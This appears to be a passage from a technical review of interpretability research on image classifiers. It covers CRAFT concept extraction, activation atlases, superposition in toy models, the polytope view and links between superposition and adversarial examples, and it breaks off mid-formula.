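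PCA gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least readable atoms, so a dictionary that fits well can still be hard for people to understand. The experiment had no group that saw single units, but other researchers have compared single units with later dictionaries.

### CRAFT

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, also fitted a dictionary for each class, but each row of their table described a crop of an image. They selected the images that a network assigned to the class, including those it got wrong, because they wanted to explain the network's behaviour rather than the labels. They cut each image into crops, enlarged the crops to full size, ran them through the network and averaged each crop's activations over all positions. For the class "chain saw", the atoms seemed to stand for the engine, the blade, heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

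Fel and colleagues argued that ICE's atoms are tied to a location, so grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom become different concepts. This criticism is puzzling because ICE puts the activation vectors from all positions into one table and ignores where they came from. Position could still have some effect in late layers, where each activation vector depends on a large part of the image.

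To find the atoms in a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and searches for the non-negative code that best reconstructs the activations. No simple formula gives this code, but Fel and colleagues worked out how it changes when the pixels change. This let them use standard heat-map methods to show where each atom is present in an image. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map showed only where the important pixels were, while the two most influential atoms seemed to stand for dirt and ski trousers, which are both common in photographs of people with shovels.

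#### Returning to an earlier layer

Some atoms were hard to interpret. One reason could be that a classifier gradually merges everything that belongs to the same class, so different concepts may share a direction by the last layer. CRAFT therefore takes the 10% of crops where a confusing atom is strongest and fits a new dictionary to their activations at an earlier layer. The new atoms are called sub-concepts.

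Fel and colleagues tested this with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different atom. The experts found it 70% of the time with the original atoms and 75% with sub-concepts, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The others improved from 61% to 67% (p = 0.043).

In a second test, participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with the other crops for its original atom or with those for its sub-concept. Both groups of participants chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. This shows that people can see how the sub-concepts sort crops, but almost any method that groups similar-looking crops would pass the same test.

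#### Measuring an atom's importance

People may find an atom meaningful even if the network makes little use of it. To estimate how much an atom matters, CRAFT multiplies the codes by random numbers m₁, m₂, … between 0 and 1, one for each atom, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. The total Sobol index of atom i is

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all m except mᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where Y is the class score. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every multiplier except mᵢ is fixed. If Y = 3m₁ + m₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If Y = m₁m₂, each atom has an index of about 0.57. These add up to more than 1 because each index includes the interaction between the two atoms.

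Fel and colleagues compared the Sobol ranking with one based on gradients, using more than 100,000 images. When they removed atoms from the reconstruction in order of importance, the class score fell faster with the Sobol ranking. Both rankings cover only what the atoms reconstruct, so an important feature that the dictionary missed would appear in neither.

#### Predicting the network's decisions

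The main human experiment tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do with new images. Participants studied a classifier's decisions together with explanations, over three sessions. The average share of decisions they then predicted correctly was:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Grad-CAM (a heat-map method) | 82% | 83% | 54% |
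| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, atoms without heat maps | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, atoms with heat maps | 94% | 86% | 52% |

CRAFT helped participants a great deal with the husky-or-wolf classifier, which had a bias they could discover. Much of its advantage over Grad-CAM came from combining atoms with heat maps, since the atoms alone did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. For leaves, two other heat-map methods came within two points of CRAFT. For foxes, where participants had to understand complex failures, they did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation, and none of the methods tested gave a clear benefit.

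### Non-negative codes as cones

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) describes ACE, ICE and CRAFT as versions of one procedure, which learns a dictionary from the activations of one class and then scores how much each atom matters to that class. The scoring step can apply methods for measuring the importance of pixels to atoms instead. A researcher can therefore combine any way of learning the dictionary with any way of scoring its atoms.

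Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, described dictionaries with non-negative codes geometrically. Such a dictionary can represent any sum of non-negative multiples of its atoms, and these sums form a cone. For example, the atoms (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) form a flat, wedge-shaped cone that contains (2, 3, 2) but not (2, 0, 0), for which the best reconstruction is (1, 0, 1). PCA does not fit this description, because its codes can be negative.

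The cone also gives a way to compare dictionaries. One dictionary can represent another's atom exactly if the atom lies inside the first dictionary's cone. This test favors wide cones. The cone of the individual units contains every non-negative vector, so it includes any atom that NMF could find. The comparison therefore also has to count how many atoms the reconstruction needs.

Very different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so Rocchi and colleagues used directions that other models had learned from human labels as a partial reference. They tested whether a few atoms of a sparse autoencoder were enough to rebuild these directions. Agreement depended on the dictionary's sparsity and size, with a "sweet spot" where it was highest. A match with human labels makes a dictionary more plausible, but it cannot show that the network uses those directions.

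### Choosing the number of atoms and the data

In all these uses of NMF, a person chooses the number of atoms. Reconstruction error cannot determine this number, because the lowest possible error never rises when atoms are added. Human labels can help, but choosing by them favours whatever level of detail the labellers used, as with the motorbike wheels.

The atoms can also depend on the algorithm's random starting point. Finding the best factorization is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case, and practical algorithms stop at solutions that small changes cannot improve. Fel and colleagues found little variation between runs in their tests of importance, but acknowledged that the solution is not guaranteed to be unique. Two runs could give similar importance curves with different atoms.

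The choice of images matters more for polysemanticity. If a dictionary is fitted only to photographs of cats, an atom's top-activating crops will all show cats, so it may look like a pure cat-face detector even if it would respond just as strongly to the front of a car. Fel and colleagues also optimized images for some of CRAFT's atoms. These images are not restricted to one class, and they matched the crops. This is reassuring for those atoms, but a single optimized image can easily miss a second meaning. A stronger test would search the whole dataset for patches that strongly activate the atom.

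Dictionaries fitted separately for each class are also hard to combine into a description of the layer. Ten atoms for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes make 10,000 atoms, compared with 2,048 units in the last layer of ResNet-50. Because each dictionary is fitted independently, the collection may contain hundreds of versions of grass or sky, and it provides no single code for an image with several kinds of object.

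Fitting one large dictionary to all the classes would avoid the duplicates. But once there are as many atoms as units, using the units themselves as atoms reconstructs the activations exactly, and plain NMF has no criterion for preferring another dictionary. An overcomplete dictionary therefore needs a further constraint, such as the penalty used in sparse coding. Fel and colleagues suggested, for a related reason, that sparsity constraints might make the factorization less arbitrary.

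## Activation atlases (2019)

Dictionaries fitted to one class at a time give no overview of a whole layer. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) produced such an overview without a dictionary. They arranged the activation vectors on a map, without decomposing them, so that a person could see the kinds of vector a layer produces.

### Building the atlas

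Carter and colleagues ran one million randomly chosen ImageNet training images through InceptionV1. For each layer, they kept the activation vector at one random position per image, avoiding the edges. For mixed4c, this gave a million vectors with 512 entries each. They found that 100,000 vectors were often enough.

UMAP, an algorithm similar in purpose to t-SNE, then placed the vectors on a plane, keeping similar ones close together where possible. *Simple Activation Atlas*, a notebook that reproduces the method, measures similarity by the angle between vectors and uses each vector's 20 nearest neighbours.

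Next, they laid a grid over the plane and averaged the activation vectors in each cell. The online atlas offers grids from 20×20 to 320×320. If the million vectors were spread evenly, a cell would contain 2,500 of them on the coarsest grid and about ten on the finest.

They then optimized an image, or icon, for each average v. If h is the activation vector that the image produces at one position, the optimization increases

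(h·v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ

With h·v alone, an image can score well by producing a very long vector that points only roughly in the direction of v. The cosine factor makes direction matter more. The notebook uses n = 4, so an angle of 45° between h and v cuts the score to a quarter of h·v.

Carter and colleagues also whitened the activations, which compensates for units that tend to be active together. This improved the icons, but they did not fully understand why. The two-unit layer in which fur adds (2, 1) and a wheel adds (1, 2) illustrates one possible reason. Along the direction (2, 1), fur scores 5 and a wheel scores 4, so an image optimized for fur might well contain wheels. If half the patches contain only fur and half only a wheel, all at strength 1, whitening turns (2, 1) into (4/3, −2/3), along which a wheel scores zero.

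Finally, they estimated each activation vector's effect on every class score, using the same activation-times-gradient method as the work on neuron groups. They averaged these attributions within each cell and labelled the cell with the class it supported most. In early layers, a texture can support different classes in different surroundings, so the averages are tiny and the top labels are fairly arbitrary.

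### How the layers differ

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads fill one corner. Below them are fur, then legs and feet, then bare ground, with sand and water beyond it. Other regions contain text, people, and fruit arranged mostly by colour. ImageNet has very few classes for people, and the cells that show people have labels such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". A label therefore names a class that the patch is evidence for, which may not be what the patch contains.

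The icons that support "cabbage" are nonspecific textures in mixed3b. In mixed4c they resemble some kind of leaf, and in mixed5b they show leaves curled into a ball. Mixed4a has one vague region for mammals. By mixed4b, people and other animals have separate regions, which become more distinct up to mixed4e.

The network seems to assemble some classes from parts. In mixed4d, the cells that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, and the water helps tell the two classes apart.

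Sand and water have separate icons in mixed4c, both of which support "sandbar", while mixed5b has icons that show them together. Carter and colleagues interpreted this as two concepts combining into a new one. But a position in mixed5b covers more of the photograph, so its activation vector will often reflect both sand and water even without any special mechanism for combining them. A person also has to find the matching regions for these comparisons, because UMAP arranges each layer separately and similar features end up in unrelated places.

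### From odd icons to patches

To study one class, Carter and colleagues mapped only the activation vectors that supported it, usually with t-SNE. They could select vectors that supported that class more than any other, or vectors that supported it strongly even if they supported another class more. The second method keeps cues such as fish for "snorkel".

In a Google blog post also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter (2019) gives several examples of atlases. The atlas for "ibex" shows horns and brown fur, but also rocky hillsides. The one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

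For pairs of similar classes, they placed each icon from left to right according to which class it supported more. Three comparisons turned up doubtful cues:

| Classes compared | Unexpected icon | Favours | Class the icon supports strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel, scuba diver | Something round, shiny and metallic | Scuba diver | Steam locomotive |
| Grey whale, great white shark | Something like a baseball | Great white shark | Baseball |
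| Frying pan, wok | Noodles | Wok | Carbonara |

Carter and colleagues tested the cues by pasting small pictures of such objects onto photographs. A small baseball changed the top class for a photograph of a grey whale to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball".

They then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches produced the intended class in about 40% of images, or 50% when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the attacks did not work merely by covering the original object. According to OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, the noodle patch succeeded 45% of the time and some other patches up to 93%.

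The noodles and the baseball probably work for different reasons. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. For the baseball, they thought the network was using one detector for both its red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They called this a "multi-use" feature, one that responds to very different concepts that look alike.

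If the baseball and the shark do resemble each other, this case differs from unit 4e:55, which responds to things with no known visual property in common. "Activation Atlas" also does not trace the effect to a unit. Each icon represents a combination of hundreds of units, so the baseball and the shark may affect different ones.

The patches are still the best evidence that the icons mean something, because the test uses ordinary pictures and the network's output. A baseball-like icon led to a correct prediction about real baseballs. However, noise is a weak control. A patch of another object, chosen without the atlas, would have been a better test of how much the atlas contributed.

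Later work suggests that patches of this kind are easy to find between similar classes. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), a person looked for real objects that resembled synthetic patches optimized to fool a network. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated this search in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*. Their program compared the synthetic patches with 265,457 natural images and picked those that produced the most similar activations. It found working patches for all nine earlier attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of.

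They also ran the search on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse, keeping ten natural patches per pair. Of the 50,000 patches, 6.9% worked on at least half the images of the original class. In all but one pair, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one image. For unrelated classes, such as clothing and vehicles, only one patch in 1,000 worked on at least half the images.

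Such patches are plentiful for pairs like the whale and the shark or the pan and the wok, so finding a few with an atlas doesn't show that the atlas gives a complete or accurate picture of how the network tells them apart. Carter and colleagues themselves expected another method to be better for a systematic search.

### One place for every vector

An atlas can be written as A ≈ ZD, with the cell averages as the atoms. As in k-means, each vector's code has a single 1, marking the cell that contains it. Unlike k-means, which chooses clusters to keep the squared error low, the atlas takes its clusters from a grid drawn over a two-dimensional projection of the data.

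An atlas therefore cannot split a vector into parts. In the two-unit layer, a patch with fur at strength 1 gives (2, 1), a patch with a wheel at strength 1 gives (1, 2), and a patch with both gives (3, 3). The atlas may show three icons, but it doesn't show that the third vector is the sum of the other two. A dictionary can represent all three vectors with two atoms. With 20 features that occur three at a time, it needs 20 atoms for 1,140 combinations. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that the atlas loses this structure, and they vaguely suspected that matrix factorization could help recover it.

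Keeping the vectors whole helps with polysemantic units. In the three-unit example with a shared cat-and-car unit, the cat vector (2, 1, 0) and the car vector (0, 1, 2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, so UMAP will probably place them far apart. Similarly, an atlas of mixed4e should put the cat faces and car fronts that activate 4e:55 in different regions, because they activate different sets of other units.

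A researcher could colour each cell by the average value of 4e:55 and look for separate patches of colour, but a monosemantic unit can also produce separate patches. For example, a curve detector responds to wheels, cup rims and the outlines of animals, which would lie in different regions of a late layer's atlas. The atlas separates the contexts in which a unit is active, but someone still has to decide whether the unit responds to the same thing in all of them.

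### What the map can hide

Averaging can create a combination that never occurs. If a cell contains equal numbers of fur vectors (2, 1) and wheel vectors (1, 2), the average is (1.5, 1.5), which has the same direction as (3, 3), the vector for a patch with both. The length of v does not affect which image scores highest, so this cell would get the same icon as a cell of patches with both fur and wheels. The icons of sand and water together in mixed5b could arise this way. UMAP tends to keep dissimilar vectors apart, so the problem should be worse on coarse grids, and Carter and colleagues warned that the wrong cell size can hide important features.

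Distances on the map are also unreliable. UMAP reduces 512 dimensions to two and preserves only some of the relations between neighbours, so a gap on the map may not exist in the layer's activation space. In mixed4c, Carter and colleagues traced paths along which the number of people or the blurriness of plants seemed to increase steadily, but they cautioned that paths that are smooth on the map may not be smooth in the original space. Changing UMAP's settings, or using t-SNE instead, can also produce a different map.

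An activation atlas can miss rare features in several ways. A feature that appears in one image in 10,000, at one of the 196 positions in mixed4c, would on average turn up less than once in a sample of a million vectors. If it does turn up, averaging it with thousands of other vectors in the same cell will hide it. A finer grid reduces this effect, but the notebook leaves cells with ten or fewer vectors blank. The notebook also moves outlying points in to the edge of the map, where they can share a cell with unrelated vectors.

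The icons also require interpretation, because optimized images can misrepresent how a network processes photographs. Carter and colleagues chose their objective, the whitening and the use of a grid largely because the pictures looked better. They tried k-means and two other clustering methods and found the resulting icons "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They did not report measuring how well people understood either kind of icon, or how much information was lost by averaging.

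### Later maps

*TopoAct* (2019) makes the averaging easier to check. It groups 300,000 activation vectors into clusters and draws the clusters as a graph, with links between related ones. For each cluster, it shows up to 15 images made from individual vectors beside the one made from the average. If the average looks like sand and water but each individual image shows only one of them, the viewer can see that the combination is an artifact of averaging.

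In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) used atlases to compare narrow and wide networks. On handwritten digits, networks with 20 and 2,048 units in the last hidden layer both reached 99.0% accuracy. The wide network's atlas had extra clusters, such as 4s with a closed top and 7s with a crossing line. Images optimized for the wide network's individual units looked less like digits than those for the narrow network's units, but its atlas icons were readable. They found the same pattern with photographs from CIFAR-10.

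They concluded that wide layers spread information over many units. But the comparison favours the atlas, because the target for each icon is an average of vectors that real images produced, so the icon should look fairly natural however the layer stores information. The target for a single-unit image is a vector with one active unit, which may never occur in a layer where many units are active at once. Stronger evidence that wide networks hold extra information came from retraining only the final layer on a new task. Wide networks did much better than narrow ones, despite similar accuracy on the original task.

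In *DORA* (2022), each point on the map instead represents a unit, and units with similar responses lie close together. A map of ResNet-18's output units grouped related classes, which is a useful check, but the meaning of those units was already known.

*Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) builds an atlas for a single feature. It maps how a layer's units excite or inhibit that feature, so images that activate the feature for different reasons can appear in different places. It also feeds each icon back into the network and colours the icon's border by the feature's actual response, which shows which icons fail to activate the feature.

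*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) maps the atoms of dictionaries learned from mixed3b. Atoms from the paper's own method, which accounts for symmetries such as rotation, formed clusters that largely matched known families such as curve detectors. The map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder had some structure within families, but the boundaries between them were much less clear. The two maps used different measures of distance, which may explain some of the contrast.

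## Why a network would mix features (2020 onward)

An activation atlas can separate the contexts in which a polysemantic unit is active, but it doesn't explain why training produces such units. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving features overlapping directions. The idea entered research on image classifiers through work on one circuit in InceptionV1.

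### A car detector spread over dog units

The circuit begins with the car unit in mixed4c, which detects windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues worked this out from the weights that connect the unit to the previous layer. The next layer spreads the unit's output over several dog units instead of having a second car detector.

"Zoom In" called polysemantic units "in some sense, deliberate" because the network separates cars from dogs before it mixes them. The paper suggested that mixing saves units for more important tasks. The network needs many units to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and a car feature can share those units as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

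To see how units could share features, suppose three units each detect a different dog breed. A dog of the first breed gives the activations (1, 0, 0), while a car gives (1, 1, 1). A later unit can detect cars by adding the three values and subtracting 2, which after the ReLU gives 1 for a car and 0 for a single dog. Another later unit can detect the first breed with the weights (1, −1, −1), which after the ReLU give 1 for that dog and 0 for a car. The three original units now carry four features, and all three are polysemantic. If an image contains both a dog of the first breed and a car, the activations are (2, 1, 1). The car unit then gives 2 instead of 1, and the breed unit gives 0, so it fails to detect the dog.

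The real circuit is good evidence that the mixing did not come from an inability to separate cars from dogs, but much weaker evidence that mixing is useful. To show that it is useful, researchers would need to compare the network with one that keeps the two apart, and check that later layers recover the car signal accurately. Training might also have left the car signal on the dog units by accident. One circuit also can't show how many features a layer represents, or how many other polysemantic units arose in the same way.

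Whatever its cause, mixing features makes circuits harder to interpret. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the connection could stand for 25 different relationships.

### A model with known features

To find out when overlapping directions are worth their cost, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m hidden values, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild them:

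h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i in the hidden layer. The network uses the same column to read the feature back out, so the readout is Wᵢ·h + bᵢ before the ReLU. Training minimizes

loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over the inputs. The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error in feature i costs. It stands for the fact that a classifier of dog breeds, for example, gains more from some features than from others.

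Without the ReLU, the network stores only the m most important features, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues gave one network five features and two hidden values. When the features were usually active, it stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

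They explained this with the loss on inputs where a single feature is active. If its value is 1, the loss over all such inputs is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the false readouts that one feature causes in others because their directions overlap. If two directions point away from each other, Wⱼ·Wᵢ is negative and the ReLU removes the false readout, so it adds nothing to the loss. A negative bias can remove small positive ones too.

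Suppose a network has two equally important features and one hidden value, and let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network can store one feature and always output the average of the other, which gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂. Both readouts are then exact unless both features are active, in which case each readout is too low by the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is p²/3.

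If both features are always active, dropping one gives a loss of 0.083 and storing both gives a loss of 0.333. If each is active 10% of the time, those losses fall to 0.031 and 0.003. The two losses are equal when each feature is active with probability p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues called the switch between the two options a phase change because the best arrangement jumps from one to the other instead of changing gradually.

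*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analysed a somewhat different toy model, in which a limited number of dimensions must be divided among features. Its phase diagram differed in detail but had the same main qualitative properties.

### Three features in two units

Three features fit into two units if their directions are 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866)

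With biases of zero and active features of size 1, the network gives these results:

| Active features | Hidden values | Readouts | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly. When two are active, it recovers each at half its size, and when three are active, they cancel out completely. These large errors are rare if each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, because only about one in twenty of the inputs with any active feature has more than one.

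This arrangement does not carry over directly to InceptionV1. After a ReLU, units are never negative, so if each feature only adds to the units, no two directions can be more than 90° apart. Any overlap is then positive, so a ReLU alone can't remove the false readouts. Later layers need a negative bias, like the −2 in the car example, or readout weights that differ from the directions. A negative bias also erases features that are only weakly present.

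The hidden layer of the toy model has no ReLU, so nothing favours its individual units over other directions, and rotating all the feature directions together would not change the output. The model therefore explains when features share a layer's dimensions, but not when they align with individual units. In a convolutional layer, the ReLU acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to align with units. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. They also report that both monosemantic and polysemantic units can form in toy networks, and that these networks can compute simple functions, such as absolute values, on features in superposition.

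"Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from its results. Its toy data are designed to have more features than the network has hidden values, and the network's only task is to reconstruct those features. An image classifier can discard anything that doesn't help it classify the image, so the number of features it needs is unknown.

### Polysemantic units without superposition, and the reverse

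Polysemanticity is an observation about what single units respond to, while superposition is a claim about how many features a whole layer represents. Either can occur without the other.

The two-unit fur-and-wheel layer has polysemantic units but no superposition, because it has as many units as features. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) likewise notes that features can be combinations of units even when there are enough units for all of them. A ReLU may do little to prevent this mixing. In the fur-and-wheel layer every activation is positive, so the ReLU changes nothing, and the next layer can undo the mixing with its weights.

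Superposition can also occur without units that look polysemantic. For example, a layer could have 400 units that each respond to a different feature, plus a car feature that raises every unit by 0.05. The layer then has 401 features and 400 units. When a car is present, the sum of all the units, multiplied by 0.05, rises by 1, so a later layer can detect cars if few other features are active. But no unit's top-activating images would show cars, so an observer who studied units one at a time would call them all monosemantic and miss the car feature. Superposition also need not produce polysemantic units if the features that share a unit are related, such as two breeds of dog.

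Counting polysemantic units therefore does not measure superposition. Mu and Andreas's estimate that 31% of units in one layer respond to unrelated concepts is consistent with a layer that has more features than units, but also with one that has fewer features than units and whose features don't line up with individual units.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, sets a higher standard of evidence. It requires that the feature directions not be at right angles and that more features be recoverable than the layer has units. This standard is difficult to meet in an image classifier because nobody has a list of its true features. Researchers choose the size of an overcomplete dictionary, so its size doesn't prove that the layer has more features than units unless the data meet the conditions for recovering the true atoms.

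### Accidents of initialization

A network might also mix features without benefiting from it. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) showed that training can produce polysemantic units even in a layer with enough units to give each feature its own.

The random starting weights connect each feature slightly more strongly to one unit than to any other. If training also favours codes with few active units, for instance through a penalty on total activity, the strongest connection grows and the others shrink until one unit represents the feature. Two features that start with the same strongest unit can end up sharing it while other units go unused.

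With n features and m units, any two features start with the same strongest unit with probability 1/m, so on average there are n(n − 1)/2m such pairs. In the simplest version of the model, only one feature is present at a time. Sharing is then harmless if the unit goes up for one feature and down for the other, because the ReLU at the output removes the negative readout. If the unit moves in the same direction for both, the features interfere and the unit stops representing one of them. About half the pairs continue to share a unit, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic units. For 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 units and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Simulations with these sizes roughly followed the formula.

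Under superposition, features share neurons because that is the best arrangement available, and sharing should become unnecessary once the layer is wide enough. In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, sharing brings no benefit. It becomes rarer in wider layers but still occurs when there is one neuron for every feature.

The simplest version of this mechanism depends on two assumptions that InceptionV1 violates. Its patches contain many features at once, which would push training to separate features that share a unit. Its units also can't go below zero after the ReLU, so one feature can't push a unit up while another pushes it down. The mechanism may be broader, since noise can also preserve the initial sharing, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Lecomte and colleagues observed the mechanism in trained models.

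*What Causes Polysemanticity?* presents accidental mixing as an additional cause alongside superposition. The car circuit fits superposition better, because the accidental process tends to leave each feature on a single unit, while the car signal goes to several units. Either explanation could be right for a unit such as 4e:55, which responds to cats and cars.

### Regions instead of directions

All these explanations assume that a feature is a direction. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) questioned this because directions leave out the network's nonlinear steps. For any fixed pattern of which units are on (above zero) and which are off, the later layers perform one linear calculation plus a constant. These patterns divide a layer's activation space into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Two units can create four regions, and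 a deep network has a vast number.

Black and colleagues proposed that groups of neighbouring regions each have a single meaning, and that a polysemantic direction overlaps with several of these groups. They pointed out that multiplying all the activations in one layer of InceptionV1 by the same number, which doesn't change their direction, can change the predicted class. For example, scaling up the activations for a photograph of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah. In a linear network, the prediction should stay the same.

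They tested the idea on a version of InceptionV1 that, unlike the original, uses batch normalization. It also has clearly mixed units, such as unit 233 in mixed5a, which responds to dog noses and metal poles. When they clustered activation vectors from one branch of mixed4c, most clusters had a single meaning, such as one type of animal. This is weak evidence for regions in particular, because very similar activation vectors usually come from similar images however the network represents features, as the cells of an activation atlas also show.

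A more specific prediction was that there are more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. Black and colleagues counted how many later units switched on or off between two activation vectors and divided by the distance between the vectors. The boundaries were slightly but significantly denser between classes. The difference grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network. But superposition predicts something similar, since ReLUs have to switch off the false readouts between overlapping features.

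Another prediction was that a scaled activation vector would change class where it crossed many boundaries. This prediction largely failed for vectors that were scaled up. The boundaries were densest about halfway between zero and the original vector, but the class often changed far beyond the original vector, where there were few boundaries.

Black and colleagues also found that NMF directions in InceptionV1 were largely monosemantic, although its units were not. This favours the view that features are directions that don't line up with units. It doesn't settle whether a layer uses superposition or has enough room for its features but doesn't align them with units, because finding a few readable directions doesn't show how many features the layer has. Black and colleagues were unsure whether regions are worth their extra complexity, but scaling shows that a direction may keep its meaning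 only within a limited range of strengths.

### Adversarial images as a test

Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might explain why the tiny pixel changes in adversarial images fool classifiers. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's readout by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features, but an attacker can choose pixel changes that do.

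Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this first in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden values. They controlled superposition by varying how often the features were active. Models with more features per dimension were generally easier to attack, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs. Training models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features per dimension, so superposition and vulnerability affect each other, at least in the toy models.

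In image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis could control robustness but not superposition. They took networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to withstand attacks of different strengths, and trained sparse autoencoders on the four main stages of each. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that a layer with less superposition has fewer features to describe, so it should be easier to reconstruct. They said they could think of no other explanation.

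Robust training might reduce the number of dimensions in which a layer's activations vary, making them easier for almost any method to reconstruct, including PCA. Having fewer dimensions could even increase superposition, since the remaining features would have less room. Repeating the comparison with PCA would be an easy way to check this explanation.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active latents for clean and attacked images. A strong multi-step attack raised the average in the last stage from 126 to 351, while a simpler one-step attack raised it only to 128. The larger increase fits the idea that attacks activate many overlapping features. However, the autoencoder may use more latents for any activation vector unlike those it was trained on. Testing images with strong non-adversarial distortions would show how much of the increase is specific to attacks.

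It is also unclear which network these measurements come from. The paper calls it ResNet-18 but lists stages of 256 to 2,048 channels, which are the sizes in ResNet-50. The last stage of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 channels.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct test, using the final layer, where the feature directions are known. It treats each class as a feature whose direction is the weight vector w used to compute that class's score. To move an image from class s to class t, an attack should push the last hidden layer's activations along wₜ − wₛ. If the class directions overlap, this should also change the score of every other class c in proportion to w_c·(wₜ − wₛ).

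In one experiment, vision transformers, which are classifiers built without a stack of convolutional layers, were trained with a narrow layer just before the class scores. When this layer had only two dimensions, the directions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes had to overlap heavily. An attack that changed the predicted class from truck to car, for instance, also raised the ship score and lowered the horse score. Leaving out the attack's source and target classes, s and t, the predicted side effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured ones. With ten dimensions, enough for ten separate directions, the correlation fell to 0.16.

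The effect appeared even without a narrow layer. In a 384-dimensional layer with no bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that accounted for most of the variation from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. In tests with ResNet-50, tighter bottlenecks also increased the overlap between class directions.

These results suggest that superposition is one cause of adversarial vulnerability, since the overlap predicts how an attack affects classes it did not target. But attacks also succeeded with ten dimensions, where ten classes need no superposition, so Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their test also concerns classes, not the features inside the network. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 class scores from 512 values, so its class directions must overlap.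 ResNet-50 has 2,048 values and could in principle keep its class directions separate, yet some of its units still respond to unrelated things.

In the toy experiments, when features were active independently, networks with different random starts arranged them very differently, even though superposition was unavoidable. So if cats and cars shared a unit in one training run but not in another, that would not prove the mixing was an accident of initialization.

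### Overlap between features that never meet

The amount of overlap between two directions does not determine how much they interfere. Olah and colleagues made this point when they argued that cars can share units with dogs because the two rarely appear together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, turned the idea into a measure for the atoms of a dictionary. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the amounts of two atoms in an activation vector, their effective interference is

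(dᵢ·dⱼ) × E[zᵢzⱼ]

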